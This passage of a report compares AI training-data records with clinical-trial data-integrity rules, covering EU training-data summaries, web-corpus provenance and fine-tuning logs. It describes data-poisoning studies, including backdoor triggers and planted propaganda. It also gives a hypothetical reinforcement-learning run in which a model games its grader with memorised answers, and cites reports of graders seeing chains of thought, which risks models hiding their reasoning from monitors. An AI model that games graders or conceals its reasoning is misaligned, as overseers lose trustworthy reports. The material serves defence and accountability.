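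xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation, and that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions of a product, and that the company has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

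On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which states have more latitude to regulate, and faulted the company for "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The company appealed. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, one judge asked California's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law during the case, but legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the country.

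### Who has published, and how well

In January 2026, five months after the EU began requiring summaries of training data, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, released a few weeks earlier, mentioned data that the company "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025).

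Most of these companies published once enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps count.

| | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Latest count | 80 | 46 |

The August figures are from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the later ones are from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, which it keeps updating. The number of summaries has doubled since August, but they still make up about two-thirds of those the lab thinks should exist. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing ones. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some models on it may not need a separate summary, because providers may use one document for several models with identical training data. In August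 the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. It has since graded summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

To grade a summary, an evaluator scores up to 242 items as 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights them by importance. A second person verifies the scores. The lab averages them into two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency is how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is. Usefulness is how easily people can find, understand and act on it.

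Of the 64 summaries graded for transparency so far, 15 got a grade in the A or B range, 46 got a C or C+, and three got a D or D+. Most of the high grades went to small or openly documented models, such as the Swiss Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI got a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness.

The grades are less precise than they look. A provider that truthfully answers "no" to a question skips the follow-up fields, so a simple data supply is easier to describe well. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, which the form has few questions about, and got an A for usefulness in the original study, since raised to A+. The published overall scores also do not match those calculated from the section scores using the method Blankvoort and colleagues describe. The eight transparency scores for Bielik,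 a Polish model, average 93%, not the reported 88%. That average would have put it above Apertus, which got an A with a reported 93%. The evaluators never saw the training data, so they could judge whether an answer was clear but could seldom tell whether it was true.

The omissions that the lab listed in August do not depend on the scoring:

- Most providers reported using Common Crawl without identifying the version. Each snapshot has its own index, so with the version an outsider could look up which pages it contains.
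- No provider had published the list of scraped domains. The lab mentioned that Reddit had sued Anthropic over alleged scraping of users' comments, and that Anthropic's summary contained nothing on the domains it scraped.
- Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, and a site owner cannot block a crawler without knowing its name.
- Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did.
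- xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.
- OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still on the lab's missing list.

An author can do little with a summary like this, because she cannot check an undated snapshot or search an unpublished list of domains. The lab concluded that most providers were treating the form as a formality. Some may have been unsure how to fill in an unfamiliar form, but naming a snapshot or a crawler requires no legal interpretation, and the form asks for the crawler's name.

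The Commission's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies. The lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is also investigating compliance with the summary requirement.

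*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern how they acquire and process training data and what the data contain. The average score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results for. The average was 58 in 2024, but the 2025 edition rewrote the indicators and added companies, so part of the fall may come from those changes. Still, most of the companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, with OpenAI down 14 points and Mistral down 37.

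### A good summary beside the ten properties

The Apertus summary is the fairest one to test, because Blankvoort and colleagues ranked it highest of the five they studied. The Swiss AI Initiative published it as a PDF covering four models, followed the template closely and filled in every field. The table compares a summary completed this way with the ten ALCOA++ properties that EMA expects of trial data.

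| Property | What a reader can learn from the summary | What only the developer's own records could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Who released the model, and the names of the large public datasets | Which program or person kept or removed a given document |
| Legible | All of it, in a standard layout | Whether anyone can still open and decode the training files |
| Contemporaneous | When data collection ended, to the month | When each processing step ran, and whether anyone logged it then |
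| Original | Where to find the public datasets | Whether the copy used in training matches the linked one |
| Accurate | Only what the developer asserts | Whether the description matches the files |
| Complete | That every type of source has an answer | Whether the list of documents has gaps |
| Consistent | The same categories as in other summaries | Whether every dataset went through the same version of each filter |
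| Enduring | The current version, with links to any earlier ones | Whether the developer still has the corpus |
| Available when needed | Anyone can download the summary | Whether an inspector could get at the data |
| Traceable | General measures on opt-outs and illegal content | What happened to any one document |

The PDF is legible and available, but it gives a reader only partial evidence of the attribution, origin and completeness of the data behind it. It gives almost no evidence of accuracy, since a careless or dishonest developer could have written the same document. The Swiss team provides more evidence outside the summary because it works in the open. For a closed model, an equally well-completed summary would leave the right-hand column just as empty. A summary's permanence can also depend on outsiders. Blankvoort and colleagues saved their own copy of each summary in case the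 provider changed it.

A more detailed summary would not necessarily be contemporaneous, meaning recorded as the work was done, either. Orr argues that people build datasets through improvised, repeated decisions and later document the work as a tidy sequence. A trial inspector would see the same problem if a nurse filled in Monday's readings on Friday. The later account may be correct, but the reasons for discarding a source are easy to misremember, and nobody can check them against an entry made at the time.

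Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission allows them to leave out information that no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, provided they identify the gap and justify it.

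## Applying the rules to pretraining data from the web

A developer can disclose only what it wrote down at the time or can still look up, so many gaps in a published summary began while the developer was building the corpus. Common Crawl already supplies part of what a developer would need to record about the hospital's page on measuring blood pressure at home for a trial inspector to accept the record. Some of the ten properties make sense for a web page only if they apply to the copy and not to the text, and the duty to keep data can conflict with a legal duty to delete them.

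### Who wrote the page, and when

EMA wants trial data to be attributable to the person or system that generated them. The hospital's page names no author, and the hospital may not know who wrote it. The crawler is easy to identify, because Common Crawl logs each capture along with a fingerprint of the page. The developer can therefore attribute the copy to the crawler, but can't attribute the text to its author. EMA does accept a blood-pressure cuff as the originator of a reading, but the cuff took the measurement, whereas the crawler only copied what someone else had written.

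Even a page's address can be a poor guide to who wrote its text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comment systems on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they checked from a recent Common Crawl snapshot. If the hospital let readers comment, a stranger's advice would enter the corpus under the hospital's address. Deduplication can also credit a whole page to the wrong site. The Olmo 3 pipeline kept the newest of any near-copies, so if an advertising site had copied the hospital's page and Common Crawl visited that site last, the pipeline would credit the advertising site.

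The date a web page was captured is reliable, but the date it was written is mostly unknown. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 over 90 to 130 over 80. A page written in 2012 and captured in 2024 would give the old threshold under a 2024 date. Corpora also mix cut-off dates. In *Olmo 3* the web pages run to December 2024, while the Wikipedia articles stop at March 2023 and one set of scientific papers at April 2023. Such records still meet the rule that records be contemporaneous, provided that the developer labels the date as the capture date and nobody later reads it as the date of the advice.

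### What the crawler saved

A nurse's worksheet is original because it is where the reading was first written down. A hospital's web page has no such fixed first version, and the hospital may edit it every month and take it down next year. A developer can preserve a capture of the page as the hospital's server sent it at a particular minute. If someone keeps that capture and can verify from its fingerprint that it hasn't been altered since, it comes close to what EMA calls a certified copy.

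Some datasets, particularly datasets of images, contain no captures. They are lists of addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten such datasets. They counted the images on web domains whose registration had lapsed, because anyone can buy such a domain and change what it serves. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset, and older datasets were more exposed. The researchers knew of no real attack that used this weakness. They recommended that dataset makers publish a hash of every item so that developers can reject downloads that no longer match, and the makers of six of the ten did so. This check also rejects images that their owners have merely resized.

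Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps the vandalised text permanently. That snapshot is contemporaneous, original and faithful, but it lacks the correction that later visitors to the page see.

For a crawled page, accuracy can only mean that the text in the corpus matches the text on the page. Even this is difficult, because the extraction program has to select which parts of a page count as its text. When Graf and colleagues ran a standard extractor over pages with comments, it kept 71.9% of the comments. For academic PDFs, the Olmo 3 developers used a model that transcribes an image of each page. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) reports that a later version of this tool scores 82.4 on the institute's own transcription benchmark. If a transcription model turns 152 into 125, it makes the same mistake as the nurse. Developers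 should check for such errors as a trial monitor would, by comparing a random sample of transcriptions with the PDFs, because they are responsible for transcription errors but not for errors on the hospital's own page.

### What the pipeline threw away

EMA considers data complete if a reader can reconstruct what happened, so an inspector would want to know what became of the 243 billion web documents that the Olmo 3 pipeline discarded. The developer could log each rejected page, or it could keep the filter code, settings and raw snapshots so that anyone who doubts a decision can rerun the filter. The Olmo 3 developers took roughly the second approach. They published their code and the document count after each main stage, and Common Crawl holds the snapshots.

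Rerunning works well for a rule that gives the same result every time, such as a minimum length, but less well for steps that compare documents with each other. The Olmo 3 developers divided the web pages into 32 parts and searched for near-copies within each, then divided them into 57 parts to search for repeated passages. Two copies of the hospital's page could both survive if they fell into different parts, so anyone repeating these steps would need to know how the developers divided the pages.

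When a filter is itself a model, investigators can repeat the filtering only if they can still use that model. The Olmo 3 developers used two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to find personal details in PDFs, and a later investigator can download the same versions. If the developers had instead sent the documents to a commercial model over the internet, and the vendor had since retired it, nobody could repeat the step. Only a log made at the time would then show why a document was removed.

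Software developers already have something like an audit trail for their code. Version-control systems record who changed which line, when, and usually why. These records cover the most consequential decisions in the pipeline, since a single changed line can remove a billion pages. However, an administrator can rewrite the history, which a trial inspector would object to, and developers still have to record which version of each filter ran on which snapshot.

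Consistency depends on the same notes. The Olmo 3 developers reused text that another project had already extracted from some snapshots, and ran the same extraction tool themselves on the rest. A trial sponsor who combined readings from two clinics in this way would have to confirm that both had used the same settings. Training software reads numbers that stand for tokens, so the archive stays legible only if the developer also keeps the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and numbers.

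### Keeping data that the law says to delete

Trial data must endure, so sponsors and clinics in the EU have to keep a trial's main file for at least 25 years after the trial ends. A developer that kept its corpus that long could investigate a model many years after releasing it. However, some of what a crawler collects is illegal to hold, and the developer may have to delete some of it on request.

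Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain situations, such as when it processed the data unlawfully. The law makes exceptions, including one for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, and lawyers disagree about how far these cover a commercial web corpus. Trial participants have no such right, because a drug would look safer than it is if everyone who fainted on it could withdraw their records. Deleting one patient's leaked file from a pretraining corpus of billions of documents would not distort anything the developer is trying to measure, so the best argument for refusing erasure in a trial does not apply to pretraining.

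The developer can delete the text and keep a record of the deletion. An entry might give a document number, the snapshot the text came from, the date and reason for its removal, and the models that had already trained on it. A drug factory does much the same when it destroys a rejected lot of lactose and records the destruction. A random document number is safer than a web address or a hash of the text, because a web address can contain a person's name, and anyone can reverse the hash of a phone number by hashing every possible phone number until one matches.

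Deleting text from the corpus does not delete it from a model that has already learned from it. One precaution is to make memorisation less likely during training. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how the Swiss developers left about 2% of the tokens out of the error that training minimises. The model therefore never learns to predict some words in each passage, and it tends to make mistakes when reproducing one. In their tests, it did not reproduce training passages word for word even after training on them 128 times.

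The hardest case so far is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image addresses with captions that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that they suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse, and outside experts confirmed about a thousand. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a version without 2,236 addresses that it had found by comparing its list with addresses and hashes from child-protection organisations.

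No retention rule could apply to such material. A developer may not keep the images to prove that it removed them, and a list of addresses marked as illegal would help people find them. The developer can safely keep hashes, which let a specialist body confirm a match without anyone sending an image. The case also supports keeping an index, since the Stanford researchers could search LAION-5B only because its makers had published one. Outsiders cannot search a corpus that a company keeps secret in the same way.

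### What a record costs and what a reader costs

This section assumes a pool of 15 billion documents, about 50% more than the 9.97 billion in the pool behind *Olmo 3*. It also assumes that a raw capture takes 30 kilobytes after compression, and that a person works 2,000 hours a year and spends one minute on each document. A 200-byte record has room for a 32-byte hash, an address of about 100 characters, the time of capture, the location of the original capture, and a code for each filter's version and result.

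| Task | Amount |
|---|---|
| Store a record for each of 15 billion documents | 3 terabytes |
| Store a record for each of the 252.6 billion pages crawled for Olmo 3 | 51 terabytes |
| Store the raw captures of those 252.6 billion pages | 7,600 terabytes |
| Read a random sample of one million documents | 8 person-years |
| Read all 15 billion documents | 125,000 person-years |

Three terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive. Records of every crawled page would fit on a few drives, but they would take up more space than the cleaned web text, which came to 36.5 terabytes for Olmo 3. This extra storage is a reason to prefer filters that anyone can rerun, rather than a log of every rejected page. Raw captures are far larger than these records. Developers who use Common Crawl do not have to store the captures, but they depend on a small non-profit to keep their evidence.

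People cannot read an entire pretraining corpus. Checking the 5.9 million data points of an average phase III trial at one minute each would take about 50 person-years, and most of the evidence from trials suggests that even this is a poor use of money. Web pages would take longer to check, because a minute is not enough to verify the facts on a page about blood pressure, for example.

People can still check the filters. The Olmo 3 developers sorted the web into 24 topics, and a reviewer could read 300 rejected pages from each in 120 hours, or three working weeks. If a filter were discarding a tenth of the sound medical pages, she would very likely find out, because the fault is common. A sample of this size could miss rarer faults.

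### Looking for 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) investigates how many planted documents it takes to change a model. The researchers, mainly from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a certain phrase but otherwise behave normally.

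An attack succeeded with 250 planted documents at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough at any size. In the largest models' training data, the 250 documents made up about one token in 600,000. Most people had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to attack.

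Anthropic points out that this pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish. The largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, and the Olmo 3 mix has 23 times as many. In a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. Still, the results give no evidence that size alone protects a corpus.

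If 250 is roughly the right number for a corpus of 15 billion documents, sampling is unlikely to find any of them. The chance that a random sample of a million documents contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 15,000,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 1.7%. To have an even chance, a developer would have to read about 42 million documents, which would take some 350 person-years. A small sample works for a trial monitor, who wants to know how common errors are, but not for a developer who wants to know whether a tiny number of particular documents exist.

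The reader would also have to recognise planted documents. Gibberish is easy to spot, but Graf and colleagues used short, natural-sounding text that favoured one company over a rival. They replaced real comments in stored copies of web pages with this text, then ran the pages through filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. After text extraction, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary ones, so the filters removed pages with planted comments only slightly more often.

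The researchers multiplied the probabilities at each stage and estimated that text planted in comments could reach a finished corpus through about 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, about twice Wikipedia's share. The estimate is probably high, because it treats every page with a comment system as open to the attacker, while moderators delete some comments and many systems require an account. In the same study, models of up to 1.3 billion parameters came to favour the company named in the planted text. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed much of this effect, especially in the larger models, which kept less than 15% of it.

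Programs can screen a corpus that is too large for people to read. Suppose a detector finds every planted document and wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000. It would flag 1.5 million clean documents along with the 250 planted ones, and one reviewer spending a minute on each would need about 12 years of full-time work. A team could do that for one corpus. But such a detector has to be designed around known attacks, and a new attack would not resemble them.

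Record-keeping helps mainly after someone has noticed a problem. Suppose a user reports that a model behaves oddly after a certain phrase, and an engineer finds the phrase on a group of websites. If the developer has a manifest, a machine-readable list of the training documents with a hash of each, she can search it for those sites. Reading a three-terabyte manifest from one drive at 200 megabytes a second takes about four hours. She might learn that the corpus holds 310 pages from those sites, that Common Crawl captured all of them in the same month, and that two of the company's five models trained on them. She can then test those two models first, remove the pages before the next run, and send the addresses and capture times to other developers who used the same snapshot.

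Without a manifest, the engineer would have to search trillions of tokens of text, if the company still had them, and guess which models had trained on them. Even with a manifest, a hash finds only exact copies, so she needs the full text to search if the attacker varied the wording. Two developers who extract text from the same page with different tools will get different hashes, so she should send capture times and addresses. A planted page can also have a perfect record, just as an invented blood-pressure reading can.

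### Health records that nobody collected for a trial

Drug regulators have had to decide how to treat real-world data that a sponsor reuses but did not produce, such as hospital records, insurance claims and disease registries. In Annex 2 to the guideline on running trials, EMA accepts that sponsors generally have no control over how such data were collected or recorded. The sponsor must judge whether the source is fit for its purpose, meaning that the data are relevant to the trial's question and reliable enough to answer it. Reliability includes accuracy, completeness, provenance and traceability. EMA does not ask the sponsor to make the records attributable and contemporaneous after the fact.

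The sponsor also remains responsible for overseeing all later processing of the data, including extraction, linkage and transformation, whoever does the work. This rule would be stricter than what pretraining developers now follow. The developers of OPEN-1B, for example, relied on other people's cleaning. A sponsor could do the same, but would have to find out how those people had cleaned the data and check that the result was good enough.

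How closely a sponsor must check data depends on how important they are to the trial's results. If hospital records supply the main result, the sponsor may need access to the patients' original notes, for instance to confirm that a heart attack took place. For exploratory findings, assessing the hospital's systems and procedures can be enough, provided the sponsor describes the limitations and justifies the approach. The sponsor must also get the hospital's agreement that regulators may see the records, and consult the regulators if the hospital refuses.

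Much of this suits web data. Common Crawl's captures are open to anyone, so the source is easier to access than in a hospital, even though no developer can sign agreements with millions of website owners. Assessing systems and procedures is also about all anyone could do for billions of pages.

It is hard to decide which documents deserve closer checks. In the blood-pressure trial, everyone knows in advance that the readings matter most. In a web corpus, a developer could remove almost any single document without noticing a difference, but the poisoning experiments suggest that an unknown group of 250 could matter a great deal. Some documents are obvious candidates. The Olmo 3 developers repeated their best pages up to seven times in the mix, and in a shorter, later stage they trained the model again on 18.3 million selected Common Crawl pages. Reading all of those selected pages would take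 about 150 person-years, so people could only check a sample even of these, but a developer could at least run its slowest and most thorough programs on all of them.

Annex 2 also assumes that a trial has a specific question, so a sponsor can judge, for example, whether insurance claims are relevant to heart attacks in patients over 65. A general-purpose model has to answer questions nobody has thought of yet, so its developer has no fixed standard of relevance and usually relies on test scores instead.

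### What an archivist would want to know

Archivists have looked after records that strangers made for their own purposes much longer than drug regulators have. They use "provenance" mainly to mean the circumstances in which someone created a document, whereas engineers use it to mean the steps by which the document reached them. Archivists traditionally keep all of one creator's records together, in the order the creator kept them, because a letter makes more sense beside the letters it answers.

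A fur trader named Johann Steinbruck kept a journal on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. A traditional archivist would file it under Steinbruck or his employer, the North West Company. A later archivist would also record the others who shaped what a reader now sees: the Aboriginal communities who taught him to write on birchbark, the Aboriginal woman he married, the family who preserved the journal, and the editors who turned it into a book in 1999.

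A pretraining pipeline removes the order and context that archivists are trained to preserve. It splits the hospital's website into single pages, cuts the disclaimer that appears on each one, sorts the pages by topic and quality, and shuffles them among billions of others. A manifest of addresses and capture times would let someone reconstruct the website, at no extra cost.

Archivists now also treat selection as part of the record, since an archive reflects the choices of whoever decided what to keep. The Apertus developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, regardless of how much toxic text the web contained in each. Their classifier was trained on examples of bias, violence and abuse, and such a filter can discard a survivor's account of abuse along with abusive text. Carlini and colleagues cite a similar warning about image datasets.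 A log entry giving the document's score and the filter's version would have all ten of EMA's properties but would not reveal this problem. A written note on who chose 5%, what else they considered and whose writing the filter might remove would be more useful.

Such notes are practical because archivists describe collections, not individual items. If a curator spent a day on each of the 1,000 largest websites in a corpus, the work would take four person-years. The objection is that the notes are interpretations. Two curators will describe the same website differently, and an inspector cannot check a description against its source as she would check a form against a worksheet. A company will also tend to describe its own choices favorably. Archivists can reply that a manifest reflects choices too, including which fields to record and whether to leave out the reasons. The manifest is clearly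 better for tracing planted pages, because a machine can search it. But an outsider would learn more about whose writing a model was trained on from a few hundred pages of honest description than from three terabytes of hashes.

### What open developers already record

Several open projects show that document-level records are practical. In its datasheet for Dolma, an early corpus, Ai2 (2023) explained that anyone could recover a page's original code by matching the document's identifier to Common Crawl's files. The current version, *Dolma 3 Pool*, contains more than nine trillion tokens, and Ai2 released it under an open licence. The Olmo 3 developers drew their training mix from it.

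A copy on Hugging Face lists each web document's address, capture date, snapshot, text hash, number of exact duplicates, cluster of near-copies, the positions of passages that deduplication marked for removal, and scores from the topic and quality classifiers. This is roughly the 200-byte record from the arithmetic above, for billions of documents.

Because the pool is separate from the training mix, an outsider can compare the two and see what the pipeline's last step left out. Pages rejected in earlier steps can't be identified this way because they have no row in the pool. The published mix is a reconstruction that includes every document that contributed at least one token to training, so a long document in it may have been used only in part. A drug factory's batch record would give the exact amount used.

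The Apertus developers published the code that rebuilds their corpus from public datasets. Website owners can tell crawlers which pages to avoid in a file named robots.txt, but many blocked AI crawlers only after older snapshots had captured their pages. In their most unusual step, Hernández-Cano and colleagues collected these files in January 2025 and applied them to everything captured since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others. A developer can therefore honour a later refusal across more than a decade of data, which many had considered impractical.

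The method has gaps that a trial's ethics board would notice. The developers checked the robots.txt files of the million largest English domains and the million largest others, so they may never have checked a small hospital's site. They treated a site's pages as usable if it had no robots.txt file or had gone offline. A block on the hospital's own site doesn't cover copies of its pages elsewhere. Anyone who reruns the code also needs the robots.txt files from January 2025, because today's files would produce a different corpus.

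To protect privacy, the Apertus developers replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers showing the type of detail removed, but left names and home addresses in place. They skipped this step for mathematics and code, where ordinary strings of digits look too much like personal details. The replacement resembles a proper correction in a trial record, since a reader can see that something has changed and the original remains in Common Crawl.

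Their report also shows why records should be kept for each model, not for a family of models. The larger Apertus model trained in five stages, each with a different mix of data. The smaller one skipped the second stage and spent longer on the first. If someone found planted pages in a dataset added in the second stage, only the larger model would need attention, unless a later stage reused that dataset.

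Ai2 has tried to connect answers to training documents with a tool called OlmoTrace. According to Ai2, the tool takes a model's answer and within seconds finds documents in the training data that contain matching text. When the developer and blogger Simon Willison tried it by asking the model about himself, the answer included two jobs he had never had, and the documents shown beside it had nothing to do with him. The tool appeared to be matching phrases. It can show that a phrase was in the corpus, which is useful to an author looking for her own sentences, but not that a particular page caused a particular answer, because no weight in the model belongs to any one page.

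## Applying the rules to fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data should fit the drug regulators' rules better than anything else that goes into a model, because the developer orders most of them, much as a sponsor orders readings from its clinics. By contrast, whoever wrote the hospital's web page did not write it to train a model, and nobody can now ask them for better records.

### How close the comparison is

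Because the developer commissions fine-tuning data, it can specify which records to keep before work begins, as a trial sponsor does in its protocol, instead of reconstructing them later. The exception is data that the developer reuses, such as users' chats with an earlier model. Those conversations took place for reasons other than training, so they are more like the hospital records that sponsors reuse as real-world data.

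The people who make fine-tuning data are easier to identify than people who write web pages, but identifying them raises a privacy problem. In a trial, the nurse who enters a reading appears under her own username, while the participant appears only as a code. A labeller is in both positions, because she makes the entry and the entry is her own opinion. The record has to show who she was, but her choices between answers about abortion or religion could expose her views to anyone who knew her name. The firm that recruits her can keep the list of names, as the investigator does in a trial, and give the developer only a code. The developer then can't tell whether the code belongs to a real person, so somebody it trusts needs the right to see the list.

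Labelling guidelines serve as a protocol, but developers want to revise them much faster than sponsors amend trial protocols. Under EMA's rules, a clinic's trial systems may not change to match an amended protocol until the necessary approvals have been received. A developer that waited for outside approval for every clarification would lose weeks. It can instead number each version of the guidelines and record that number with every label. If version 3.2 turns out to contain a bad instruction, the developer can then find every label made under it.

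There are few enough labels for people to check by sampling. At five minutes each, a reviewer can check 300 random labels, the sample size that suffices for a trial database, in 25 hours. But she has no worksheet to compare them with, so she has to decide what counts as a fault, and honest people disagree about which answer is better. Sampling is also much less useful in reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own data by attempting tasks that a program or another model scores.

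### A label kept to trial standard

Suppose a labeller compares the two answers about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets and clicks the wrong one. A record that met the trial rules might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Label 20417: "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" |
| Answer A | Full text (an unqualified yes), written by model M7, saved version 12 |
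| Answer B | Full text (a warning and advice to ask a pharmacist), written by model M7, saved version 15 |
| Labeller | Code 4471; the vendor holds the name |
| Guidelines | Version 3.2 |
| First entry | 3 March 2026, 10:09 UTC: prefers A |
| Correction | 5 March 2026, 15:05 UTC: prefers B; entered by 4471 after a reviewer's query; reason: "clicked the wrong answer" |
| Training runs | Run 30 (4 March) used A; run 31 (10 March) used B |

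The last row has no counterpart in the nurse's audit trail. Her correction reached the database before anyone analysed the trial, but the labeller made the correction after run 30 had trained on the wrong label. The entry lets the developer find the affected model and, if there are hundreds of such corrections, decide whether to repeat the run.

The labeller's correction is harder to trust than the nurse's. EMA wants any correction supported by source records from around the time of the original entry. The nurse had her worksheet, but the labeller has only her memory, so an inspector cannot tell whether she fixed a slip, changed her mind or gave in to pressure from the reviewer. The developer could ask labellers to type a one-line reason with each choice. At 30 seconds each, this would add about 420 hours of paid work for 50,000 labels. The developer could instead ask for reasons only on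 questions about medicine, weapons or self-harm, following the trial principle of concentrating on critical data.

A developer's staff will sometimes think a labeller is wrong. Because training data are an ingredient of the model, staff can train on their own judgement without the agreement that a trial sponsor would need to change data. They should still keep the original label and add theirs as a second one, under their own code. If they overwrite the original and the company later says publicly that people preferred its model's answers, it will have lost the evidence for that claim.

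### A grader that changes midway

In reinforcement learning, a grader takes the labeller's place. Suppose a task requires the model to write a program that averages a patient's blood-pressure readings, and the grader runs the program on five test lists. After two days, an engineer notices that the model's programs no longer calculate anything and return the five expected answers instead.

| Time (UTC) | Who | Event | Grader |
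|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 09:00 | Run 52 | Training starts | Version 1 |
| 6 May, 11:20 | d.roy, engineer | Pauses the run and reports memorised answers | Version 1 |
| 6 May, 14:05 | d.roy, engineer | Installs a grader that invents new lists each time; run resumes | Version 2 |
| 6 May, 16:30 | l.chen, reviewer | Scores 640 stored attempts again and keeps the old scores; passes fall from 400 to 150 | Version 2 |

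The last entry follows a rule that software teams can easily skip. When a trial's computer system changes, EMA wants the people responsible to consider the data already collected as well as the new data. Here the second scoring shows that 250 of the 400 rewards went to cheating. A trial sponsor could correct the values and recalculate the result, but the developer cannot, because each reward has already altered the model's weights. The developer can return to a copy of the model saved before the cheating began, or continue with the current model and pass on a note of the defect. Without the log, the drop in the pass rate on 6 May would look as if the model had got worse.

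Developers have already made mistakes of this kind. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. If a grader scores the reasoning as well as the answer, the model may learn to omit incriminating thoughts. OpenAI had a policy against this, but its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders saw the reasoning during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear reduction in how well it could monitor the models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

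A new automated system found the error by scanning past training runs, which is possible only if the developer has kept enough of each run. The safety group Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, notes that the faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts and guesses that the run may have involved ten trillion tokens. That is about 70% more than the whole Olmo 3 pretraining mix. At four bytes a token, it would take up 40 terabytes, which a developer can store but people could not read through.

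Anthropic made a similar error. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from Redwood Research, describes a fault that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the scoring process and went unnoticed across three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller fault had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. After a serious breach, EMA expects a sponsor to analyse the root cause, fix it and confirm that the fix works. If the log for each grader version listed what that grader could read, a developer could check for this fault with one query before starting a run.

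### Vendors and contract research organisations

Developers who buy labels from data vendors could model their contracts on the drug industry's. Under EMA's rules, a sponsor and its contract research organisation (CRO) put their agreement in writing before the work starts, and any task the agreement does not mention stays with the sponsor. The CRO must let auditors and inspectors see its records and premises, and the sponsor must oversee whatever the CRO passes on to subcontractors. Under similar terms, a data vendor would name its subcontractors, admit the developer's auditors, and keep its list of labellers for as long as the developer keeps a model trained on their work.

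A contract between a developer and a data vendor cannot replace a regulator. FDA caught Raptim because the agency could compare measurements from studies the laboratory had run for different sponsors. A vendor could sell nearly the same invented labels to two developers, and neither would know, because each keeps its fine-tuning data secret. A CRO that regulators publicly reject also loses all its clients at once, while a vendor may lose only the client that caught it, and that client has little reason to publicise the matter.

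Developers can check labels by testing the model trained on them, whereas a regulator cannot repeat a trial to check a CRO's figures. If the labels are useless, the model should fail to improve. Testing is less likely to catch labels that teach the intended skill along with something nobody thought to test.

### Labellers who pass off a model's work

A labeller who lets a chatbot do her work, like someone who invents a trial participant, is paid for an observation that never took place. A monitor can expose the invented participant by asking for hospital notes and a signed consent form. A labeller's judgment leaves no such records, so a vendor has to look for patterns in the labels, as sponsors' statisticians do when they compare data from different clinics.

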